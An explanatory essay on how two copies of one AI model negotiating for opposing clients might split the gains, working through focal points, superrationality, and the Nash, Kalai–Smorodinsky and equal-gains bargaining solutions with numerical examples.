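# How copies of one AI model would divide the gains when they bargain for opposing sides

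## What do two copies of one AI model divide when they bargain for different people?

People and companies have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents, programs that use a language model to exchange messages, make offers and close deals for someone. When both parties to a deal use agents, the agents may run on the same model. That happened in *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let agents trade its employees' belongings. In one deal, an employee sold another a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair, and Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated for both of them. The seller's agent asked for about $75. The buyer's agent brought up the tires and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

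A price halfway between two opening offers can divide the gains unevenly, because those offers may have little to do with what the two people gain. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $40 for the bike and the buyer would have paid at most $70. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $5. If the seller's minimum was instead $60 and the buyer's maximum was $100, then at $65 the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $35.

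Agents already bargain with each other outside such trials. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) covers research on consumer markets where shopper and merchant each have an agent, and reports that these agents are coming into use. MIT Sloan ran a competition in which agents entered by people from more than 40 countries held more than 180,000 negotiations. In September 2026 Anthropic followed its first market with *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books for employees in six offices. If a few models come to serve most of the market, two strangers who each hire an agent will often be using the same model.

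Agents might bargain over more than prices. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) uses "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, algorithmic trading and diplomacy between national AI projects.

### Two firms with 100 to divide

In an invented example, firm A owns the design of a new pump, and firm B owns a plant that can make it. Together they can earn 100. Without B, A can earn 40 by licensing the design to another manufacturer. B's plant suits no other product, so B earns nothing without A. Each firm cares only about money and values every extra unit of it equally. Each has an AI model bargain for it, and both models are given all of these numbers.

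Each firm here is a *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf a model bargains, and the model instance that bargains for it is its *delegate*. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes the principal-agent problem, which economists have long studied, as the possible mismatch of interests when one party acts for another. The two delegates are *copies* if they are instances of the same model with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The copies still receive different inputs, since A's delegate is instructed to do well for A and B's delegate to do well for B.

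The *whole pie* is the 100 that the two sides divide if they agree. The *surplus*, or the gains, is the whole pie minus what the two sides would get without a deal, which is 100 − 40 − 0 = 60. A firm's gain is what it gets beyond its no-deal payoff. If A gets 70 and B gets 30, each gains 30, half of the surplus. If each gets 50, A gains 10, one sixth of the surplus, and B gains 50, the other five sixths.

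The same arithmetic applies to a sale. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer with reservation price *b* (the most the buyer will pay) bargains with a seller with reservation price *s* (the least the seller will take). The surplus is *b* − *s*, the two sides' shares of it sum to one, and a larger share indicates a more effective negotiator. When two copies of one model bargain, one can therefore do better on this measure only if the other does worse.

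An *outside option* is the best a principal can get by walking away to someone else. A's outside option is worth 40 and B's is worth nothing. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs that a bargaining solution takes as the result of no deal. The natural choice here is (40, 0), with A's payoff first, but the disagreement point can differ from the outside options. Suppose the other manufacturer's offer stays open all year, and neither firm earns anything while A and B keep talking. A theorist could then take the stalemate, (0, 0), as the disagreement point and treat A's 40 as an exit that A may or may not have reason to use. The choice between (40, 0) and (0, 0) can change the recommended division substantially.

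*Bargaining power* is whatever lets one side obtain more. A can credibly turn down 35 because it has the other manufacturer to go to. Patience also helps. If B has a loan to repay next month and A is happy to wait until spring, B has a reason to settle early and for less. A credible threat or commitment helps too. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that commits never to accept less than 50%. If the other side believes this, it gains nothing by asking for more than the remaining half.

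Commitments can also prevent a deal. DiGiovanni describes two agents that lock in demands of 50% and 70%, and each fall back on their outside option. If A's delegate insists on 70 and B's delegate insists on 50, the demands add up to 120. A leaves with 40, B leaves with nothing, and they lose the 60 they could have shared.

### Focal points

Any division that gives A more than 40 and B more than nothing is better for both firms than no deal. A would rather accept 41 than walk away, B would rather accept 1, and each delegate knows this about the other side. How much A's delegate should ask for depends on what it expects B's delegate to accept, which depends on what B's delegate expects A's to hold out for, and this reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

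The economist Thomas Schelling suggested one in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People who need matching expectations can settle on an outcome because it stands out to all of them. Schelling called this a *focal point*. In the best-known example, as retold by the American Economic Association, he asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many picked the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. The station works if each person expects the other to think of it, even if it is no better a place to meet than any other.

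At least two ways to divide the 100 from the pump deal stand out, whereas hardly anyone would think of 63 and 37. One is to split the whole 100 equally. The other is to set aside the 40 that A could earn anyway and halve the rest, which gives 70 to A and 30 to B.

### Superrational reasoning

Copies have good reason to expect the other side to think as they do, which strangers usually lack. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his *Scientific American* columns, Douglas Hofstadter worked out what might follow from this expectation in the prisoner's dilemma.

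In Hofstadter's version, two players who cannot contact each other play once. Each sends in the word "cooperate" or "defect". They each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

In the standard analysis, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $5 and cooperating pays $3. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. Two players who reason this way both defect and get $1 each, although they would have received $3 each if both had cooperated.

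Hofstadter objects that this analysis varies one player's choice while holding the other's fixed. If both players reason correctly about the same problem, an argument that convinces one will convince the other, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both write down 39. The players will therefore make the same choice, which leaves only $3 each or $1 each, so both should cooperate and get $3. Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. More loosely, superrational reasoning means choosing on the assumption that someone who reasons as you do will choose in a matching way. Randomising does not improve the result, because if both players cooperate with the same probability *q*, each earns 1 + 3*q* − *q*² on average, which is highest when *q* is 1.

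Hofstadter accepts the obvious objection that one player's choice has no effect on the other's. But a player's own conclusion is evidence about what a similar player will conclude. A pupil who corrects an answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change anyone else's answer, but should now expect the other pupils to have written 39.

Hofstadter tried this with twenty friends, each of whom sent in a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. At least three of the six had other motives: one had flipped a coin, one thought cooperating would feel better, and one did not want to go on record as a defector.

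This is poor evidence that people reason superrationally. It matters less for copies, because Hofstadter's friends were different people with different habits of thought. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld distinguishes a version of the game in which the players know that they are all rational from one in which they know only that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Copies of a model fit the second description. They don't need to be ideal reasoners, because a shared mistake leads to matching choices just as a shared insight does.

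The match does not have to be perfect, either. Suppose a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, whether that choice is to cooperate or defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. For two copies with different instructions, *p* may be below 100% and still exceed that threshold. This calculation will not persuade someone who thinks only the causal effects of a choice should count. Oesterheld accepts that the case for defecting is correct on that view, even against exact copies, but thinks sufficiently similar players should cooperate.

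### Why dividing a pie is a different problem

Superrational reasoning settles the prisoner's dilemma because the two players face the same options with the same payoffs and, once their choices have to match, both prefer $3 each to $1 each.

That isn't true of the pump deal. Every division that uses up the whole 100 is efficient, meaning neither firm can get more without the other getting less. Here are four of them.

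| A gets | B gets | A's gain over no deal | B's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 59 | 1 | 59 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 59 | 1 |

A likes each row better than the one above it, and B likes each row less. Suppose each delegate picks the division that would be best for its own client if the other delegate agreed. A's delegate picks the last row and B's picks the first. They have reasoned in the same way, and their demands add up to 158.

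Some of Hofstadter's argument carries over. Both firms do worse without a deal than in any row of the table, so two delegates that expect to be equally stubborn have a shared reason not to be very stubborn. This is a reason to reach some deal, but it doesn't determine which row they should choose.

Another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia Dilemma, has the same difficulty in a purer form. Twenty people each receive an offer of a billion dollars, which goes to whoever replies, provided that exactly one person does. If all twenty reason alike, nobody wins whether they all reply or all hold back. Their best option is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only on one particular number, which produces a winner a little more than a third of the time and gives each person just under a 2% chance. People who think alike and stand in identical positions need dice, or some difference between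 them, to agree on unequal roles.

The pump deal is not symmetric, since A can earn 40 without it and B can earn nothing. It is unclear how superrational players should treat this difference. Abram Demski and others point out in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. The principle is clear enough for symmetric games, where a player reasons as if it controlled the other's policy. Fourny (2017) likewise describes Hofstadter's superrational players as players of symmetric games.

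So it is unclear which division the copies would settle on. Bargaining theory offers several candidates, including the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the equal split, which weigh the two sides' claims by different formulas. The division also may not reflect the firms' positions. Two delegates that think alike might treat their clients as alike too, and A would then get 50, only 10 more than it could have had without B. The 60 could go mostly to either client, including the one with the weaker position, or some of it could go to the *model provider*, the company that trains the model and sells access to it, which here has both firms as customers.

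## How do the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-split solutions divide the same gains?

The standard model of bargaining comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. It represents a bargaining problem using only a pair (*S*, *d*). The feasible set *S* contains every pair of payoffs (*x*, *y*) that the two firms could agree on, with A's payoff first. The disagreement point *d* is the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree. For the pump deal, *S* consists of all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 100, and *d* is (40, 0). A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one point of *S* for every such problem.

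The payoffs are *utilities*, numbers that represent how much a person wants something, based on the gambles that person would accept. If someone would be equally happy with a sure $25 or a coin toss for $100 or nothing, the utility of $25 is halfway between the utilities of nothing and $100. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each of the two firms values every extra unit of money equally, so money itself can serve as its utility. Bargainers may also agree to toss a coin between two deals, so theorists assume that *S* is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it.

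Nash assumed that the bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. Few pairs of people fit this description. Two copies of a model come closer if both know what the deal is worth to each side, although their different instructions might still make one the better negotiator.

Theorists read a bargaining solution either as a description of what bargainers will do or as a compromise that an arbitrator might recommend, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Nash meant his as a description. The question about copies also calls for a description, so the fairness of a principle matters here only if the copies would reason from it. All the solutions below depend only on *S* and *d*, so a patent licence and a bicycle sale with the same *S* and *d* get the same division, which some critics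 find implausible.

### The Nash solution

Among the deals that leave neither side worse off than no deal, the Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*), where (*x*, *y*) are the payoffs from the deal and (*a*, *b*) is the disagreement point, the payoffs without one. In the pump deal, if A gains *g* then B gains 60 − *g*, and the product *g*(60 − *g*) is largest when *g* is 30. A then gets 70 and B gets 30, for a product of 900. An equal split of the whole 100 would give a product of 10 × 50 = 500.

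Nash listed four conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution should meet, and proved that only maximizing the product of the two sides' gains meets all of them.

*Efficiency*, also called Pareto optimality, excludes any deal that could be improved for one side without making the other worse off. Giving A 69 and B 30 fails because one unit goes to nobody. Dropping the axiom changes little. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) recounts that the economist Alvin Roth replaced it with the requirement that both sides gain something, and the Nash solution was still the only one that satisfied all the axioms. When Roth required only that neither side lose, the rule of never making a deal also satisfied them.

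*Symmetry* requires that both sides get the same payoff when the problem looks the same after they trade places. Nash took this axiom to express equal bargaining skill. Without it, the other three axioms allow a family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximise (*x* − *a*)^*p* (*y* − *b*)^(1−*p*) for some weight *p* between 0 and 1. In the pump deal, A would then get 40 + 60*p*, anywhere from 40 to 100. Theorists use unequal weights to represent differences in bargaining power, such as one side's greater patience.

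*Scale invariance* means that changing the zero or the unit of either side's utility leaves the deal unchanged. If B starts counting its profit in cents, the firms should still sign the same contract. Dropping this axiom allows rules that compare one side's utility with the other's. One such rule, the utilitarian solution, maximises the sum of the payoffs. It doesn't select a division in the pump deal, because every division of the 100 has the same sum.

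The remaining axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that if some possible deals are removed but the one the bargainers would have chosen is still available, they should still choose it. Nash argued that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise to ignore some of the others, as long as the fair one remains available.

The proof uses all four. Scale invariance lets us choose the zeros and units of any problem so that no deal is worth (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a pair and (1, 1), weighted heavily towards (1, 1), would have a product above 1. So *S* fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose upper edge is the line on which the payoffs add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution of that larger set. Since (1, 1) is also in *S*, independence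 makes it the solution of the original problem too.

This argument always compares the real problem with an imaginary one that has more options. The comparison is questionable if the extra options would have changed either side's bargaining position. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes the long-standing criticism that the axiom holds the choice fixed even when losing options shifts the balance of power between the two sides.

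### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Under the Nash solution, a party can also lose when new options improve its prospects. Suppose two firms cannot pay each other and must choose among three contracts, worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or a lottery over them. Without a contract they get nothing. The problem is symmetric, so the Nash solution is (75, 75). Now add a fourth contract worth (100, 70). For any amount the first firm receives, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), because the product of the two payoffs there is 7,000 instead of 5,625, and the second firm gets 5 less.

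*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces independence with *individual monotonicity*. Under this axiom, if one side's best possible payoff stays the same, and the other side can now get at least as much as before for every payoff to the first, then the other side must not end up with less. This rules out what happened to the second firm.

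Again only one rule meets all four conditions. It uses each side's *ideal payoff*, the most that side could get from a deal the other would still accept. If the ideal payoffs are *M* for A and *N* for B, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best point of *S* at which

(*x* − *a*)/(*M* − *a*) = (*y* − *b*)/(*N* − *b*).

Each side thus gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. With the four contracts, each firm could gain at most 100, and a lottery between (0, 100) and (100, 70) gives each an average of about 76.9. Neither firm loses from the new contract.

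The proof compares the full set of possible payoffs with a smaller set inside it, whereas Nash's used a larger set that contains it. We scale the payoffs so that failing to reach a deal gives (0, 0) and the ideal payoffs are (1, 1). The proposed solution is then some point (*z*, *z*). The smaller set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*z*, *z*). It is symmetric, so its solution is (*z*, *z*). The full set contains this smaller one and has the same ideal payoffs, so by monotonicity its solution must give each side at least *z*. Since (*z*, *z*) is efficient, no other point in the full set does this.

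In the pump deal, A's ideal is 100, which leaves B with 0, the same as it would get without a deal. B's ideal is 60, since A would refuse less than 40. Each could gain at most 60, so equal fractions of their maximum gains are equal amounts, and the result is again 70 for A and 30 for B.

That calculation ignores deals that A would refuse. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal (1978) in which each side's ideal is its best outcome of any kind, acceptable or not. B's ideal then rises from 60 to 100, and the equation becomes (*x* − 40)/60 = *y*/100. Since *x* and *y* add up to 100, A gets 62.5 and B gets 37.5. But B has no real prospect of getting 100, and Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, objects that using an ideal the other side would reject makes a side's sacrifice look artificially large. The objection seems right for two well-informed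 delegates, since each knows which offers the other would turn down, but a delegate that thought loosely about "the most my client could get" might still use the variant.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof holds only for two sides. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a three-person case where the rule gives each person 0.6, even though one could get 0.7 while the other two still get 0.6.

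### Equal gains

Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that no rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance can also satisfy both independence and monotonicity. The *egalitarian solution* gives up scale invariance and satisfies both. It picks the best point of *S* at which the two sides' gains are equal, *x* − *a* = *y* − *b*. It is one of the rules that divide the gains in a fixed ratio, here one to one, which Kalai (1977) treats in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*.

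Kıbrıs characterises the egalitarian solution by four axioms. The first is symmetry. The second is a weaker form of scale invariance, under which moving the zero of a side's payoff scale leaves the deal unchanged but changing its unit may not. The third, *strong monotonicity*, is stricter than Kalai and Smorodinsky's version because neither side may lose when more deals become possible, whichever side the new deals favour. The fourth is a weak form of efficiency, which excludes a deal only if another would be better for both sides. For example, if neither side has an outside option and B can use at most 30 of the 100 units, strictly equal gains would give A 30 as well and waste the other 40. Weak efficiency allows this because no alternative is better for B. An obvious repair is to keep raising A's payoff once B can gain no more.

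If utility is measured in money, the egalitarian solution of the pump deal is also 70 and 30, an equal split of the gains. But this solution depends on the scale chosen for each side's utility. If each unit of money to B counted as two units of utility, equal gains would require *x* − 40 = 2*y*, and A would get 80 and B only 20. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would stay at 70 and 30.

A negotiation that Nalebuff took part in shows how comparing the value each side places on money can go wrong. A partner 2,000 times the size of his company could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. The larger company proposed to keep 80% of the saving, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so it would need far more dollars to benefit as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80%. Both arguments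 assume that the larger company values money less, but they lead to opposite splits. Two delegates that share a model could get stuck on this as easily as people do, unless they compare only dollars.

### Splitting the gains and splitting the whole

All three solutions divide the gains from the pump deal the same way because its efficient deals lie on a straight line, where each unit A gives up goes to B. Nash noted this case at the end of his paper, where he wrote that each bargainer makes the same money profit when money is a good enough measure of utility for both sides.

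Many other rules give the same result. Rachmilevitch points out that any solution with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance picks the midpoint of a straight-line problem like this one, because a change of units can always make the problem symmetric. Each side gets the average of its best and worst acceptable payoffs, which is 70 for A (halfway between 40 and 100) and 30 for B (halfway between 0 and 60). The result doesn't depend on independence or monotonicity, the axioms on which Nash disagreed with Kalai and Smorodinsky.

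An equal split of the *whole* gives each firm 50. All three solutions would give the same division if the disagreement point were (0, 0), so splitting the whole equally is best understood as splitting the gains equally while ignoring A's other offer. If that offer were worth 60 instead of 40, A would earn more by taking it than by accepting half of the whole.

Another weakness of splitting the whole equally is that the size of the whole depends on the bookkeeping. Suppose A could license its design to the other manufacturer and also work with B, which would add 60 to the 40 from the licence. As before, A earns 40 without B, B earns nothing without A, and together they earn 100. But the whole can now be counted as the 60 from working with B, and splitting that equally leaves A with 40 + 30 = 70 instead of 50. Solutions that count from the disagreement point give A 70 and B 30 whichever way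 the whole is counted.

### A risk-averse client

The solutions give different divisions when the efficient deals don't lie on a straight line. In the next two cases, A and B again have 100 to divide, but neither has an outside option, so splitting the gains is the same as splitting the whole 100. The table shows how much of the 100 A receives.

| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
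| Both value every unit equally | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B's utility is the square root of its money | 66.7 | 61.8 | 50 |
| B can use at most 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |

B's square-root utility makes it cautious. A coin toss for 100 or nothing gives B an average utility of 5, half the square root of 100, which is the same utility B gets from 25 for certain. A is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about the average amount of money, so it values the same toss at 50.

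The Nash solution maximises *x* × √(100 − *x*), where *x* is A's share. At an equal split, moving one unit from B to A raises A's payoff by 2%. B's money falls by 2%, but its utility falls by only about 1%, so the product goes up. The product stops rising when a small transfer changes both utilities by the same percentage, which happens when A has twice as much money as B. A therefore gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3.

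Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each side gets the same fraction of its ideal utility. A's ideal is 100, and B's is 100 units of money, or 10 of utility. Solving *x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10 gives about 61.8 for A and 38.2 for B. Kıbrıs uses the same pair of utilities in an example where the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the candidate's tariff on European goods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cautious candidate gets a tariff of 1/3 under Nash and 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

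The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give a side more when its opponent is more cautious, a general result that Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981. If both sides are equally cautious, neither gains an advantage, so two sides with square-root utilities get 50 each. This is a plausible description of bargaining if the sides see it as a risk of ending up with nothing, because the side that fears the risk more has more reason to give way. It looks worse as a recommendation, since a client may be cautious because they are poor and need the deal, and would get less as a result.

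The equal split in the table is of money. A split that gave both sides equal gains in *utility* would depend on the units, even with the same two clients. If both sides count in hundreds, so that the whole pie is 1, A gets 61.8. If they count in single units, A gets about 9.5, because B's square-root utility rises quickly over the first few units of money and very slowly after that.

All of this assumes that both delegates know how cautious B is. If B's delegate could hide it, B would get 50 under the Nash solution instead of 33.3. Kıbrıs works through a small game in which each side declares a utility function and the Nash solution then sets the tariff. Each side does better by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other declares, so they end up with a tariff of one half. Kıbrıs credits Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979) with the result that the Nash solution gives an equal split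 when two sides divide a single good and can misstate their attitudes to risk.

### A client who can use only half

In the other case, the 100 could be hours on a shared machine. A has work for all of them. B's job takes 50 hours, and extra hours are useless to B.

The Nash solution gives each side 50 hours, which makes the product of their gains 2,500. Giving A more would lower the product, and B would waste any hours beyond 50. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the ideals are now 100 hours for A and 50 for B. Each side gets the same fraction of its ideal, two thirds, so A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3.

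The argument for 50 and 50 relies on independence. If B could use all 100 hours, the two would be in identical positions and would split them equally. B's limit only removes deals in which B gets more than 50 hours, and nobody would have chosen those, so removing them should not change the split. Nalebuff finds this argument unsettling. In his version, two people share a serving of broccoli and one of them wants only two thirds of it, so that person gets credit for giving up food he never wanted. In the machine example, the Nash solution gives B everything it can use and A only half of what A can use.

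Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A loses out if B finds more work and can now use all 100 hours. Every earlier deal is still possible, but A's share falls from 66.7 to 50. This violates strong monotonicity. The egalitarian solution satisfies it by giving A 50 in both situations. Which solution is preferable here depends on whether B's extra work gives B a strong enough claim to the machine to justify A's loss.

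Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, treats the same case with both sides' payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. He proves that no other two-person problem puts the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions further apart on that scale. He thinks that the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises B's advantage and that Kalai–Smorodinsky ignores it. Another rule, proposed by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1953, hands out the gains a little at a time, each time recalculating the most each side could still get. It gives A about 60 hours and B about 40.

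Nalebuff also applies Nash's axioms to what each side *gives up* relative to its ideal, instead of to what it gains. In the broccoli example, this gives the midpoint of the efficient deals. In the machine example, the midpoint is 75 hours for A and 25 for B. Nalebuff rejects the argument for the midpoint because it depends on imaginary deals that one side would refuse. He proposes applying independence only when each side's ideal stays the same. Together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a continuity condition, this weaker axiom limits A to between 50 and 66.7 hours, with the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions at the two ends.

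Two delegates could therefore agree on almost every principle and still be 16.7 hours apart. To agree on a split, they would need to expect each other to use the same rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) suggests that the Nash solution could be a focal point for similar reasoners.

### What matters when the two sides haggle over a price

Most haggling over a price looks more like the pump deal than like either of these cases. A dollar off the price costs the seller a dollar and saves the buyer a dollar. Neither side has a limit on how much money it can use, and for a small purchase neither has much reason to be cautious about risk. The efficient deals then lie on a straight line. If the whole pie is *P* and the disagreement point is (*a*, *b*), all three solutions give A

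*a* + (*P* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*P* + *a* − *b*)/2.

The choice of solution has no effect here, but every extra unit in A's disagreement payoff gives A another half unit.

In the sale of the folding bike, all three solutions would set the price at $55 if the seller's limit were $40 and the buyer's $70, and at $80 if the limits were $60 and $100. The agents agreed on $65, which matches neither.

Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, show that all the major solutions also coincide when the disagreement point depends on what each side threatens to do, as long as there are two players with full information who can pay each other in money.

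In the pump deal, it matters little whether the copies use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and much more whether both start from the 40 that A could earn elsewhere. If they do, A gets 70. If B's delegate persuades A's delegate that the other manufacturer would pay only 20, A gets 60. If they take the stalemate at (0, 0) as the disagreement point, A gets 50.

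## Does identical reasoning by itself fix how the copies split?

Identical reasoning fixes the split when the two sides are in identical positions. Suppose firm A loses its other manufacturer, so that neither firm can earn anything without a deal. Each delegate writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each firm gets what its delegate asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Game theorists call this a demand game.

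Standard game theory leaves the result open. If B's delegate demands 30, A's does best to demand 70. If B's demands 80, A's does best to demand 20. Every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. (The Nash solution is a separate idea, and picks a single division.)

Copies can go further if a delegate may treat its own choice as evidence about the choice of its twin, the other copy, and does so only to get more for its client. If the two delegates have the same instructions apart from the client's name, each can expect the other to write down the same number. Demanding *x* then earns each client *x* if *x* is 50 or less, and nothing if it is more, so the best common demand is 50. Randomising, which helped in the Platonia Dilemma, doesn't help here. If both delegates randomise in the same way,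 their clients earn the same on average, and that average cannot exceed 50 because the two payoffs never add up to more than 100.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the copies may not always make the same choice. Suppose a delegate thinks its twin will make the same demand with probability *p* and will otherwise demand 60. Demanding 40 earns 40 either way. Demanding 50 earns 50 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so it is better when *p* exceeds 80%.

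### The same rule can produce different demands

If A has its other offer back, worth 40, the delegates still share their weights, but A would get 40 without a deal and the other client would get nothing. The copies share a rule that turns a situation into a demand, and the same rule can produce different demands in different situations. Here are four such rules.

| Rule that both copies follow | A's delegate demands | B's delegate demands |
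|---|---|---|
| Demand half of the whole | 50 | 50 |
| Demand the client's no-deal payoff plus half of the gains | 70 | 30 |
| Demand all of the gains if the client has the better outside option, and none if it has the worse one | 100 | 0 |
| Demand all of the gains if the client has the worse outside option, and none if it has the better one | 40 | 60 |

Both copies do the same thing in every row, but they get 50 and 50 if that means demanding the same amount, and 70 and 30 if it means demanding the same share of the gains. Both descriptions of acting alike are equally accurate.

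A little notation shows how much freedom this leaves. Let *f*(*s*, *t*) be the amount that the rule tells a delegate to demand when its own client can earn *s* without a deal and the other client can earn *t*. The demands fit together and waste nothing if

*f*(*s*, *t*) + *f*(*t*, *s*) = 100.

When the two clients are in the same position, *s* equals *t*, so the two terms are equal and each must be 50. In the pump deal, the condition becomes *f*(40, 0) + *f*(0, 40) = 100. This is one equation with two unknowns, and every efficient division satisfies it.

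The delegates also prefer different rules, A's the third and B's the fourth. They might rank the rules the same way if they had to choose before learning which firm they would serve, but each already knows its firm.

Nash's symmetry axiom doesn't fix the split, because it requires equal payoffs only in symmetric problems. Treutlein states a version called *anonymity*, under which exchanging the two players' positions must exchange their payoffs. In the pump deal, if B had the offer of 40 and A had none, B would have to get whatever A gets now. A rule that gives A 99 satisfies anonymity as long as it would give B 99 if B had the offer instead. The three bargaining solutions give 70 and 30 because they also measure A's payoff from 40 instead of from zero. A copy that divides the whole equally rejects that step and still respects symmetry.

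Philosophers who discuss the prisoner's dilemma have used a similar idea, the mirror principle, which holds that two people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) traces it to Lawrence Davis in 1977 and Roy Sorensen in 1985. The principle does not apply to two delegates whose situations differ.

### Which action is the matching one?

Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who share cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Player 1 has one cake of each flavour, player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and player 3 has one strawberry cake. They know one another's tastes but cannot talk, and each may send the others as much cake as they like.

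If player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, all three would gain. Counting a cake of the less-liked flavour as 1, player 1's utility would rise from 3 to 5, player 2's from 3 to 4 and player 3's from 1 to 2. But infinitely many other exchanges would also benefit everyone. Oesterheld points out that the players could know that their decision algorithms are identical and still have no good way to decide how much vanilla player 1 should expect back for sending player 2 some strawberry cake.

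Treutlein's way around the problem is for all the players to adopt the same goal, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. This prevents the waste that can occur when players favour themselves. Suppose each of two agents can either keep some amount for itself or give the other slightly more than that amount. If both favour themselves a little, both keep, and each ends up with less than if both had given. He proves more generally that when players' contributions add up, the outcome is efficient if they all maximise the same sum, with a positive weight for everyone. If they maximise different sums, they can leave gains unclaimed.

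The weights are still undetermined. Every efficient outcome maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights, so choosing the weights is the original bargaining problem in another form. In the pump deal, equal weights on money give the utilitarian solution, which doesn't determine a division, and unequal weights give all the gains to the firm with the larger weight. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but he calls this criterion underspecified because it depends on what we compare the compromise with and on whether a participant who contributes more should gain more.

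A formula that ignores what people can get without a deal may not help everyone. Treutlein gives an example in which two players scale their utilities to have the same variance and then maximise the sum. Compared with no cooperation, one player gains 3 and the other loses 1, so the second player has no reason to take part.

### Finnveden's asymmetric deals

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that agents who never interact can cooperate because each one's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. Finnveden tries to identify the matching action directly, by defining "action" broadly enough to include deciding by a certain procedure. Two agents with different options can't take the same concrete step, but they can both look for a joint plan and then carry out their own parts of it.

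The plan has to meet three conditions. The agent looking for it must expect to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing its own aims. Every other participant must expect the same. And the plan must be easy to converge on, for example because it is efficient, divides the gains fairly and stands out as a natural choice.

In the simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Each thinks following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure is for both to pay, each expects to gain $0.50 by following it, which is $1.50 from the other's higher chance of paying, minus the $1 paid.

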